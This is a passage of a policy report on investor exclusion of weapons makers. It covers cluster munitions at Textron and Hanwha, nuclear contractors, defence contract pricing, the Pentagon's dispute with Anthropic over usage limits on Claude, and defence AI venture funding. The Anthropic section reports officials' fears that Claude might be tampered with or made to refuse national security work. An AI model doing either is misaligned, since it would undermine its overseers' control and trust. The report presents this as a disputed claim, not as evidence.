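Textron, an American maker of aircraft and weapons, produced the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the last cluster munition made in the United States. In 2008, the Council recommended excluding the company. On 30 August 2016, Textron announced that it would end production, and it made its final delivery in 2017.

Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the US securities regulator, gives reduced orders as the reason for the decision to end cluster-bomb production. The company had relied on foreign customers, whose purchases needed approval from both the US administration and Congress, and the political environment had made approval difficult. The notice does not cite investors as a reason. In ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016), a Textron spokesman defended the bomb as "smart" and "reliable", so the company had not accepted its critics' view of the weapon.

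Outside evidence supports Textron's account. Saudi Arabia had used the bomb in Yemen, where researchers documented duds that the design was supposed to prevent. In May 2016 news came out that the Obama administration had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to the Saudis. The next month the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of barring funds for such transfers. The US government had not budgeted money to buy the bomb for its own forces since 2007 (Abramson and Jensen, 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*), so Textron had no domestic orders to replace the foreign ones.

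Campaigners nevertheless saw Textron's decision as a success for divestment. Their best evidence is an analyst's comment in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. The analyst wrote that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it could open the shares to most of Europe. The theory of exclusion predicts this reward. But the analyst was writing after Textron had announced the decision, and there is no sign that the company's managers had the benefit in mind.

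Textron also kept making the bomb for eight years after the Council's recommendation, then stopped within months of losing access to an important buyer. Financial institutions still had nearly $25 billion invested in Textron and its component supplier Orbital ATK in 2016, so neither company lacked willing investors. Exclusion may have made the weapon easier to give up, but the loss of orders was almost certainly the main reason Textron stopped making it.

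Profundo, a Dutch research firm, warned that Textron had not acted on principle when it stopped producing cluster munitions and might reconsider if American politics changed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Newsletter by Profundo discusses Textron's withdrawal from producing cluster munitions*.

### Hanwha

Hanwha is a South Korean conglomerate whose businesses range from weapons to solar power. The Oil Fund excluded it in January 2008 over cluster munitions. As late as 2018, Hanwha had not answered PAX's requests for information or said publicly that it would stop producing cluster munitions, according to Stop Explosive Investments.

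In July 2020 Hanwha announced that it would move its cluster munitions business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). Hwang reported in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* that Hanwha said the move would resolve uncertainty over international standards and improve its brand value, and that it cited the importance investors now gave to ESG criteria.

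In November 2020 Hanwha agreed to sell 78 per cent of KDI for 7.8 billion won, about $7 million, to a company set up mainly by the employees who were moving to KDI. It planned to give those employees the rest of the shares, according to Park, in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*. The sale price valued the whole business at only 10 billion won, about $9 million.

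Financial pressure seems to have mattered more at Hanwha than at Textron, but much of it fell on another part of the group. Hanwha's solar company tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 but gave up. According to Hwang, in *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*, the cluster munitions business had affected the group's efforts to sell renewable energy abroad, and disadvantages in overseas sales led Hanwha to sell KDI rather than keep it as a subsidiary. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Cluster Munitions Be Supplied to US Forces in Korea for Ukraine?* attributes the original spin-off to growing European investment restrictions.

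Low demand probably contributed too. A defence ministry official said that no South Korean company produced cluster munitions in 2020, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*. Hanwha gave up a business worth about $9 million, which may have produced nothing that year, to protect a much larger one.

The Oil Fund readmitted Hanwha in 2021, after the Council on Ethics (2021) confirmed that the company had sold all its interests in KDI. The sale met the investors' demand in full, but The Asia Business Daily's *Russia's Stockpile of 'Crime Bullets'... Does Our Military Have Them Too?* reported that KDI went on developing cluster munitions for a South Korean rocket launcher under another owner.

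KDI's new owners also had less to fear from investors, because they had no solar business to protect and pension funds had no stake in the company to sell. The *Cluster Munitions & Anti-Personnel Mines Exclusion List* (2026) of Ireland's state investment fund, ISIF, still includes five South Korean companies, but neither Hanwha nor KDI is among them.

Government demand has also revived production elsewhere. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but production has since resumed under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department. Mines Action Canada takes this example from the *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, which found new production in nine countries, including South Korea.

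### Nuclear weapons producers

Investors have excluded nuclear weapons makers for about as long as they have excluded makers of cluster munitions, but with much less apparent effect. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), the latest report from the Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign, profiles 25 companies heavily involved in nuclear weapons work. It describes no large producer that left the business because of investors.

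Jacobs Solutions came off Muñoz and Snyder's list, but the work continued at another company. In September 2024 Jacobs spun off the business that helped run the Nevada National Security Site, part of the American nuclear weapons complex. That business merged into Amentum, a newly listed company, which replaced Jacobs on the list. Muñoz and Snyder do not link the spin-off to exclusion by investors.

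Three of the five nuclear contractors that the Oil Fund readmitted are also on the 2026 list, two of them under new names. They are BAE Systems, Leonardo (formerly Finmeccanica) and RTX, which was formed when United Technologies merged with Raytheon. All three hold nuclear weapons contracts worth billions of dollars. The overlap may partly reflect different definitions, since the campaign began counting work on nuclear-armed submarines in 2023. Still, readmission evidently did not mean that a company had left the nuclear weapons industry for good.

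Giving up one weapon didn't necessarily get a company off the Oil Fund's exclusion list. Norway's finance ministry kept some companies excluded after they had stopped making cluster munitions, the original reason for their exclusion, because they also made key components for nuclear weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Private finance for the industry has grown. Muñoz and Snyder found 301 financial institutions with significant ties to the 25 companies, up from 260 in the previous analysis. Investors held $709 billion of the companies' shares and bonds in 2025, up from $514 billion a year earlier. Much of the increase probably came from rising share prices, which bring a company no new money. But between January 2023 and September 2025, banks also provided about $300 billion in loans and underwriting (arranging and guaranteeing the sale of new shares and bonds),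 nearly $30 billion more than in the previous analysis.

The potential value of the contracts helps explain why producers keep making the weapons. Hanwha's managers had to give up a business worth about $9 million, whereas General Dynamics has outstanding nuclear weapons contracts worth at least $28 billion, and Honeywell has at least $75 billion worth. No measured effect of exclusion on a share price would persuade Honeywell's managers to give up that much revenue.

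Norway may soon remove whatever incentive excluded producers have to change what they make. The Gjedrem committee's proposed exemption would readmit several of them without any such change, according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*.

### How stigma works

Hanwha's difficulties with its solar business illustrate how a stigmatised company can lose business whatever happens to its share price. A bank or customer that knows little about the company may stay away mainly to avoid criticism for dealing with it.

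Exclusion only works if the people a company depends on agree that the weapon is wrong. European lenders broadly agreed that cluster munitions were. Nuclear weapons producers mostly rely on governments that consider the weapons essential, and on financiers in the same countries. Of the 301 financiers Muñoz and Snyder identified, only three, all South African, come from a country that has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. An exclusion list can make an existing objection harder to ignore, but there is little sign that it can create one where governments and banks consider the weapon acceptable.

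Stigma also attaches to the company's name, so the company can escape it by selling the business. Hanwha did this, as did the mining company Rio Tinto, which the Oil Fund excluded over environmental damage at the Grasberg mine in Indonesia. Rio Tinto sold its interest in the mine in 2018, and the fund readmitted it the next year. A sale ends the seller's involvement, which satisfies an investor who wants to avoid complicity, but it doesn't close the mine or stop production of the weapon.

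### Whether a promise of readmission works better

Stigma gives a company a reason to change only if changing removes the stigma. In *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier make a similar argument about financial incentives, that investors often do more good by holding shares in a company from a harmful industry if it has taken corrective action than by excluding the whole industry. A blanket exclusion still applies to a company that reforms, so it gives managers no financial reason to reform.

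Suppose an arms maker is worth $10 billion and exclusion lowers its value by 1 per cent, or $100 million. Its cluster bomb business is worth $40 million. If the excluding investors refuse to hold any arms maker, closing that business costs the company $40 million and doesn't bring them back. If they promise to return once the business is closed, and their return restores the full $100 million, the company comes out $60 million ahead. But if the business they object to is worth $2 billion, the company keeps it under either policy.

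Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier acknowledge that investing in a reformed company also helps it to grow, including in any harmful business it keeps. When Hanwha announced the spin-off, it said it would invest more in laser and precision-guided weapons. An official in the South Korean defence industry, quoted in Hwang's article on the group's ESG strategy, described a wider shift from weapons of mass destruction to AI weapon systems. An investor who rewarded companies for giving up cluster munitions could therefore have helped to fund military AI.

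The promise of readmission also has to be credible, and investors have often been slow to keep it. The Norwegian pension fund KLP readmitted Hanwha only in November 2025, five years after the spin-off (KLP, 2025). The shipping company Korea Line last sent a ship to be scrapped in Bangladesh or Pakistan in 2020, but the Council on Ethics did not recommend ending its exclusion until April 2026 (Council on Ethics, 2026). The list of decisions on the Council's *Cluster munitions* page includes no revocation for Textron. A manager who looked at these cases would not expect a quick reward for giving up a weapon.

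*Tilting the Wrong Firms* offers some support for rewarding companies that change. It covers 9,130 listed companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022 and separates what each company promises, such as policies and targets, from what it achieves. Among companies that were improving or had begun to make commitments, a one-standard-deviation increase in ownership by responsible investors was associated with a cost of equity 27.3 basis points lower. These companies then set more ambitious goals and registered more patents, and their results improved in later years. Responsible investors' purchases had no such effect on companies that already performed well.

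This is consistent with the argument by Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier that investors achieve more when their money depends on improvement, but the two differ on when the reward should come. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier would reward a company that had already taken corrective action. The responsible investors in *Tilting the Wrong Firms* bought more of a company when its promises improved and did not respond to changes in its performance. They also kept their votes while they waited.

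Rewarding promises is riskier with weapons than with pollution. A company that promises to cut its emissions will eventually have to publish figures that others can compare with the target, but a military supplier can attract investors with a policy on responsible AI while keeping the details of its classified work secret. None of the 14 aspects of company behaviour in the study concerns weapons or military customers. The reduction in the cost of equity is also modest, at about a quarter of the 100-basis-point margin on the drone factory in the earlier example, so losing it would not have stopped the project.

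The study shows only an association. It uses earlier ownership to predict later financing costs, but investors may have been good at spotting companies that were about to improve anyway. The case for conditional readmission rests more on its logic than on evidence from arms makers. That logic is still strong, because a company has no financial reason to meet investors' demands if they will exclude it either way.

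### Evidence that excluded companies cut their emissions

Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin are more hopeful than Berle and colleagues, and conclude in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective* that exclusion compels companies to become more responsible. They examined 156 companies that the Oil Fund excluded between 2000 and 2019. After exclusion, the companies' carbon ratio, a measure of their carbon dioxide emissions, fell and their ESG scores rose. The companies also spent more on equipment and research, and those that spent more tended to cut emissions further. The changes were larger after 2015 and in countries where people were more aware of climate risks.

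The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A coal-burning utility can cut its emissions considerably and still earn too much from coal to get off the exclusion list. Berle and colleagues would count that utility as still excluded, while Chowdhury and colleagues would count it as improved. Counting only revocations may therefore understate what exclusion achieves.

Other research on responsible investors is divided. Rohleder and colleagues found that companies reduced their emissions after mutual funds sold their shares, but Heath and colleagues found that socially responsible funds did not change companies' behaviour (both cited in Berle and colleagues).

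The effect of exclusion is also hard to separate from other changes that affected these companies. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, regulators, customers and lenders pressed heavy polluters to cut emissions, and cleaner technology became cheaper. Chowdhury and colleagues adjusted for differences between industries and tested for missing factors, but a company that the fund singled out as an extreme polluter probably faced more of this pressure than its competitors. The increase in spending is also surprising, because the companies should have invested less if exclusion worked by making capital more expensive.

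The finding doesn't apply well to weapons makers. A power company can lower its emissions and still sell the same electricity, but an arms maker that stops making a weapon loses every sale of it. An arms maker could also improve on all of Chowdhury and colleagues' measures while still making the weapon, for example by putting solar panels on a missile factory. Higher research spending, which they interpret as investment in cleaner production, might mean that an arms maker was developing new weapons.

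The closest equivalent for military AI would be a change in how a company sells a product, such as adding a human approval step or keeping better records of how the military uses it. Exclusion might encourage such changes, because they cost much less than leaving the market, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI targeting?

The companies that gave up cluster munitions had several advantages that suppliers of AI targeting software, such as Palantir with its Maven Smart System, mostly lack.

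The most important condition for Textron and Hanwha giving up cluster munitions was that the weapons earned them little. Textron's orders were drying up, and Hanwha's whole cluster munitions business was worth about $9 million. By contrast, Palantir's Maven is growing quickly, and government work is central to the company's business. A large cloud company comes closer to meeting this condition, because a single targeting contract might be a tiny part of its revenue, though it might also lose other government work if it gave up the contract.

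The companies' governments also resisted little. The US government had stopped budgeting for Textron's bomb and was blocking its sale to Saudi Arabia, so Textron's withdrawal did not upset an important customer. The Pentagon wants more AI, however, and a supplier that stopped making targeting software to please investors could expect the kind of reaction Anthropic met when it insisted on limits.

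Investors and campaigners agreed on what they objected to, and a widely supported treaty defined it. No such treaty covers AI targeting, and even a UN ban on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to Maven. Many of the people whose disapproval would hurt a supplier may think the software legitimately helps soldiers, or even helps them avoid hitting civilians.

It was also easy to tell when a company had complied. Singapore Technologies Engineering published one sentence about mines and cluster munitions, and the Council confirmed by email that the statement covered the whole group. A software company could declare that it no longer sells systems that identify or select human targets, but outsiders could not inspect a classified network to check. It could also transfer the work to a separate company, as Hanwha did. Software is easier to move than a munitions factory, and the original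 company might keep supplying the general-purpose model that the software runs on. Nuclear weapons campaigners already have trouble classifying suppliers of this kind. Muñoz and Snyder put some makers of the supercomputers used in nuclear simulations on a watchlist, separate from the 25 companies they profile in full.

AI suppliers best meet the condition of having other business to protect. Hanwha wanted to sell solar power in countries where cluster munitions were considered disgraceful. Palantir has its work for health services to protect, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have far more civilian customers to lose. If exclusion changes one of these companies, the pressure will probably come through those customers and employees, and the company will probably give up a small contract it can easily do without.

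## Government contracts and who pays when a supplier's capital costs more

Even if exclusion raised a military supplier's cost of capital, the defence ministry that is its main customer could offset much of the increase by promising years of orders, paying higher prices or putting public money into the company. The ministry can also act against a supplier that limits the military use of its products, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

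### How much suppliers depend on government

Governments provided about half of Palantir's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Commercial customers provided $1.168 billion of the $2.313 billion total, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. The remaining $1.145 billion, or 49.5 per cent, came from governments. The US government alone provided about 41 per cent of total revenue. Both government shares include civilian agencies, so the military shares were smaller.

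Palantir's dependence on government is falling, but only because its commercial business is growing even faster than its government business. Total revenue rose 96 per cent in a year and commercial revenue 113 per cent, which implies that government revenue grew by about 80 per cent. In the United States, commercial revenue exceeded government revenue for the first time, as Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*. Commercial customers may therefore have gained influence over the company. But to satisfy investors who object to its government work, Palantir's managers would have to give up a large and fast-growing business.

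Other suppliers vary widely in how much they depend on government sales. The US government accounted for 73 per cent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2024, according to the company's annual report. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). The contract ran for two years, so the yearly share was probably nearer half a per cent.

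The published value of a military AI contract is often a ceiling, and the government may spend less. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its main Maven contract with Palantir to about $1.3 billion. A few months later the US Army replaced 75 separate contracts with a single agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over up to ten years.

Maven has since become a more secure source of income. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", meaning it would have its own place in the department's long-term budget plans. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing" (DefenseScoop, 2026). He wanted the change finished by the end of the fiscal year in September, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* called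 an ambitious deadline. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, were already using the system (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026).

Steady government orders make a supplier less risky to finance. A bank that expects Maven to bring in money for years has less reason to charge Palantir a high interest rate, and shareholders have less reason to fear a collapse in sales. The Pentagon's commitment could easily lower Palantir's cost of capital by more than exclusion raises it. Washington can also pressure investors, as it did after the Oil Fund excluded Caterpillar.

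### How US rules treat the cost of money

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US federal purchases, a contractor cannot claim the interest on its loans or the expense of raising new capital as a cost of the contract.

A contractor can instead claim an allowance called the facilities capital cost of money, which covers the cost of the money it has invested in buildings and equipment for the contract. The allowance is the value of those facilities multiplied by an interest rate that the US Treasury resets every six months. At a rate of 5 per cent, a contractor with $300 million in facilities can claim $15 million a year, whether its investors want a return of 8 per cent or 9 per cent. The rate is the same for every contractor, so a company that pays more for capital because investors exclude it gets no extra allowance.

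The company can still try to recover the difference through its profit. When Pentagon officials negotiate a price from a contractor's costs, they usually set a profit target using a formula called the weighted guidelines. The formula allows more profit for difficult work, for contracts that put more risk on the company and for investment in equipment. On some fixed-price contracts it also compensates the company for financing work before the government pays, but again at the Treasury's rate. No part of the formula depends on what the company's investors demand. Officials might still agree to a higher profit, especially if they have no other supplier, but the company has to bargain for it.

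### Who pays an extra $5 million

Suppose a military AI firm has invested $500 million in a contract that brings in $1 billion a year, $80 million of it profit. Exclusion then raises the firm's cost of capital by one percentage point. Its investors now require another $5 million a year, or half a per cent of the contract's revenue. If the firm borrowed the $500 million and has to refinance it, the $5 million is extra interest. If shareholders provided the money, the firm receives no bill, but the contract has to earn $5 million more to be worth doing. (If the $1 billion were spread over five years, the extra cost would total $25 million, or 2.5 per cent of the contract.)

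One percentage point is a high assumption. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate 0.44 basis points, which would add $22,000 a year to costs.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's permitted costs plus a fee. Such contracts are common for research and for weapons nobody has built before. The extra $5 million is not a permitted cost, and if the fee is fixed, it stays at $80 million, so shareholders bear the whole increase until the contract ends. Before the next contract, the company can ask for a fee of $85 million. On costs of $920 million, that would raise the fee from 8.7 to 9.2 per cent, still below the legal limit of 10 per cent for most fixed-fee work (15 per cent for research and development). If officials agree, taxpayers bear the cost from then on.

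Under a fixed-price contract, the company has promised to deliver for $1 billion whatever its costs, so shareholders again pay at first. At the next tender, if investors have excluded only this company, a rival with cheaper capital can undercut it, and it has to accept a lower profit or risk losing the work. If investors have excluded every bidder, all have the same reason to raise their prices, and the government will probably pay most of the increase.

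When investors exclude a whole industry, they raise the cost of capital more widely, but they also make it easier for suppliers to pass that cost on to the government. If investors instead exclude a single company for its conduct, more of the cost stays with that company's shareholders, who can replace its managers.

Commercial software subscriptions give the supplier the most freedom to set prices. When the Pentagon buys a product that companies also buy, officials generally compare its price with market prices and do not ask for certified figures on the supplier's costs. The supplier absorbs the extra $5 million until the subscription is renewed and can then charge whatever the customer will accept. If officers in every command depend on the software, an increase of half a per cent is unlikely to make the Pentagon switch. A software firm may not need the increase, because it usually has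 less money invested per dollar of sales than a weapons factory. With $100 million invested instead of $500 million, the extra cost would be $1 million.

The company would keep the contract in all three cases. The contract earns $80 million, so giving it up would cost shareholders far more than exclusion does, even if they bear the full $5 million.

The calculation changes when investors exclude a very large company over a very small contract, because exclusion raises the cost of all the company's capital. A cloud company with $200 billion of capital would have to earn an extra $20 million a year if its cost of capital rose by one basis point. A military contract worth $100 million a year at a 10 per cent profit margin earns $10 million. On these numbers the company should drop the contract, provided the investors would then return. But managers can't detect such a small change in their cost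 of capital, and few funds are willing to exclude companies of this size. The company would also have to consider what else the government might do if it withdrew.

### Public money in place of private capital

Governments can also reduce a supplier's need for investors by paying early. Under some US contracts the Pentagon makes progress payments, which cover part of a company's costs before it delivers anything. In 2020 the Pentagon raised the usual rate for large contractors from 80 to 90 per cent. A large contractor that has spent $500 million on unfinished work now has to fund $50 million of that itself instead of $100 million. If its cost of capital rose by one percentage point, it would pay an extra $500,000 a year, half as much as under the old rate.

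Since 2025 the US government has also become an investor itself. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a producer of rare earth magnets, and to lend it $150 million. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, and two large banks committed $1 billion towards a new factory. The next month the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, partly with money meant for making military chips. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of the arms maker L3Harris.

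A fairly small amount of public money could cancel the effect of exclusion. If the government lent the firm in the earlier example $125 million at 4 percentage points below the rate private investors charge, the firm would save $5 million a year, the same amount that exclusion had added to its costs.

These deals show that the US government will provide capital when it thinks private investors are supplying too little for something the military needs. They are not evidence that governments are rescuing companies from ethical investors. Washington's main concerns were dependence on China and shortages of important parts, and the companies make magnets, chips and rocket motors, which need expensive factories. AI software firms have had less need of such help because private investors have been eager to fund them.

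European governments have concentrated on increasing their own purchases. In 2025 the EU created SAFE, a €150 billion fund that lends to member states for joint arms purchases, including military AI. The loans go to governments, but suppliers benefit from the larger orders.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while those terms applied. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the arrangement broke down.

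In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

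Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and had offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth saw Anthropic's restrictions as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, and that its increasingly hostile comments to the press had increased the risk.

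On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Within days, Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk. On 4 March, after signing the memo justifying the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

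Courts have since reached opposite conclusions on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic could not access models already running on military systems, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence for this but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

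On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to.

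The threatened loss was far larger than the contract's value. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction in March limited the damage, but any supplier thinking of dropping a small military contract to satisfy investors now has to consider whether the government might target the rest of its business.

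The appeals court gave little weight to such losses when it refused in April to suspend the designation. It described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

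The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop the two prohibitions, but it had the power to replace the company and make an example of it. An investor who wanted Anthropic to keep its limits could count its refusal as a success, even though the military moved most of the work to other suppliers.

### What Anthropic's investors did

Anthropic's largest investors mostly tried to calm the dispute. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with Amodei, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Some investors also approached people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Anthropic's products at every Pentagon contractor, which could have hurt its sales to businesses, the source of about 80 per cent of its revenue.

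Anthropic's biggest backers said little in public, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Amazon's Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. Amazon also sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, so it had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel. A technology industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia, another investor, sent the Pentagon a letter of concern, but the letter did not name Anthropic.

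Smaller investors were divided. Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic. One fund manager said he did not agree with the company's position. Another respected it but warned that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. A third thought the dispute would win the company millions of supporters, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if that did not happen. One of the six had recently sold their holding, but Mathews does not say why.

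In April a group that the legal directory Chambers describes as "values-led investors" filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers. The group included the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which organises shareholder campaigns. It is unclear whether any of them owned shares in Anthropic.

Anthropic said its limits were essential to its founding purpose, and investors do not seem to have been the reason for them. Some investors were frustrated with Amodei, and a person briefed on the talks told Reuters that it was "an ego and diplomacy problem". But investors recognised that he could not give in without alienating employees and the many consumers who had started using Claude because of his stance. In early March, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. This supports the idea that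 civilian customers and staff can influence a supplier more than its shareholders do.

Private investors do not appear to have abandoned the company either. Shortly before the dispute peaked, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The government's lawyers later cited a further rise in its value as evidence that the measures had done no lasting harm, while Lin attributed the rise to her injunction.

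### How buyers can impose restraint

A defence ministry can also use its buying power to limit what suppliers make and how armed forces use those products. The clearest precedent is cluster munitions. Textron almost certainly quit making them for lack of orders, after the US government had stopped buying them and held up sales to Saudi Arabia.

The Pentagon already has its own directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The rules affect every company that wants to sell the Pentagon an autonomous weapon, including unlisted firms such as Anduril that divestment hardly affects. However, the Pentagon largely decides what counts as "appropriate", and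 the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

Individual contracts can also include restrictions. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic's two prohibitions for about two years, and other suppliers say they have similar ones. An OpenAI official said in March that her company's limits were the same as Anthropic's, even though OpenAI had just reached a classified agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". The disagreement is partly about whether a contract that permits all lawful uses can also contain a meaningful prohibition.

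In a January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put the same clause in every AI contract, which shows how quickly a buyer can change the terms for a whole industry. A defence secretary who wanted stricter limits could use the same method to require, for example, that a person approve each target and that suppliers keep records for inspectors. Competition between suppliers would then favour restraint, because a company that refused those terms would lose the work to one that accepted them. Competition discourages restraint when a single company sets its own limits, since it could lose the work to a supplier without them.

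Legislators could go further by banning particular uses. If contracts allow any lawful use, such a ban would apply to every supplier's model without renegotiation. It would also be harder for the next defence secretary to undo than a directive or a contract clause.

Enforcement would still depend on the government. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract, and the company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or shut the model down once it was running. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision. Only people with access to the military's systems, such as its inspectors or congressional investigators with the right clearances, could check whether officers were following a rule.

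## Private funding of defence AI companies

Anduril, Shield AI and Helsing are unlisted, so divestment hardly affects them, but unlike Palantir, they depend on new money from investors. Anduril raised $5 billion in May 2026, more than twice its 2025 revenue. If an investor turns down such a round, the company has less to spend unless someone else provides the money.

When some investors refuse to fund the leading defence AI companies, others currently provide the money. Helsing had more offers in 2026 than it wanted to accept, so a refusal by ethical investors would have changed little except who owned it. Refusals probably did hold back some smaller European firms, especially before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it is hard to tell how many investors objected to weapons and how many thought the firms were a bad risk.

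### How pension money reaches a start-up

Most pension funds and university endowments invest in start-ups through venture capital funds, which typically run for about ten years. Investors commit money at the start, and the fund's managers draw on it as they choose companies to back. Investors can't easily withdraw after committing, so a pension fund that objects to weapons has to act before it signs, either by staying out of the fund or by negotiating what the managers may buy.

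If an investor negotiates a restriction on weapons in a fund's main agreement, the managers can't put anyone's money into them. A side letter, which is a private agreement between the fund and one investor, might only excuse that investor from deals it objects to.

Suppose a pension fund supplies $50 million of a $500 million venture fund, and the managers want to invest $20 million in a maker of attack drones. If a side letter excuses the pension fund from the investment, the other investors cover its $2 million share and the drone maker still gets $20 million. If the pension fund instead gets a weapons ban into the main agreement, the drone maker gets nothing from the venture fund. The pension fund has then blocked the whole investment with a tenth of the money, which no investor can do by selling a tenth of a listed company's shares.

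Managers will accept a ban like this only if they need the investor's money, so a small new fund is more likely to agree than a famous one. The European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that puts public money into venture funds, surveyed 1,201 fund managers in 2025 and found that raising money was still difficult, so many European managers have had good reason to accept their investors' conditions.

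A few large pension funds also invest in companies directly. CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, joined a funding round for the military AI company Helsing in July 2026, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Pension fund joins US$1.8 billion funding round for defence startup*. CPP's money went directly to Helsing, whereas ABP's sale of its Palantir shares three months earlier took no money out of Palantir. Norway's Oil Fund couldn't have made the same investment because its mandate largely limits it to listed companies, so its exclusion list has no direct effect on these rounds.

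### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of total funding depend heavily on what counts as defence technology. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) reports that Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025, then a record. Its competitor PitchBook had counted $12.3 billion for 2026 by June, according to BeInCrypto's *Wars Have Driven $12.3 Billion in VC Investment Into This Sector*. S&P Global, which uses a much wider definition, put the 2025 total at $29 billion (Struta, 2026). All three show rapid growth, but their figures are not comparable with one another.

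CryptoRank's *Defense Startup Funding Hits An All-Time Record* lists the largest rounds in Crunchbase's count for 2026. Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic, which makes autonomous boats, raised a combined $8.75 billion, about 60 per cent of the five-month total.

The military AI firms Shield AI, Helsing and Anduril raised money on the following terms. The terms for Shield AI and Helsing come from the companies' own statements (Shield AI, 2026; Helsing, 2026), and those for Anduril come from *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026).

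| Company | Date | New money | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
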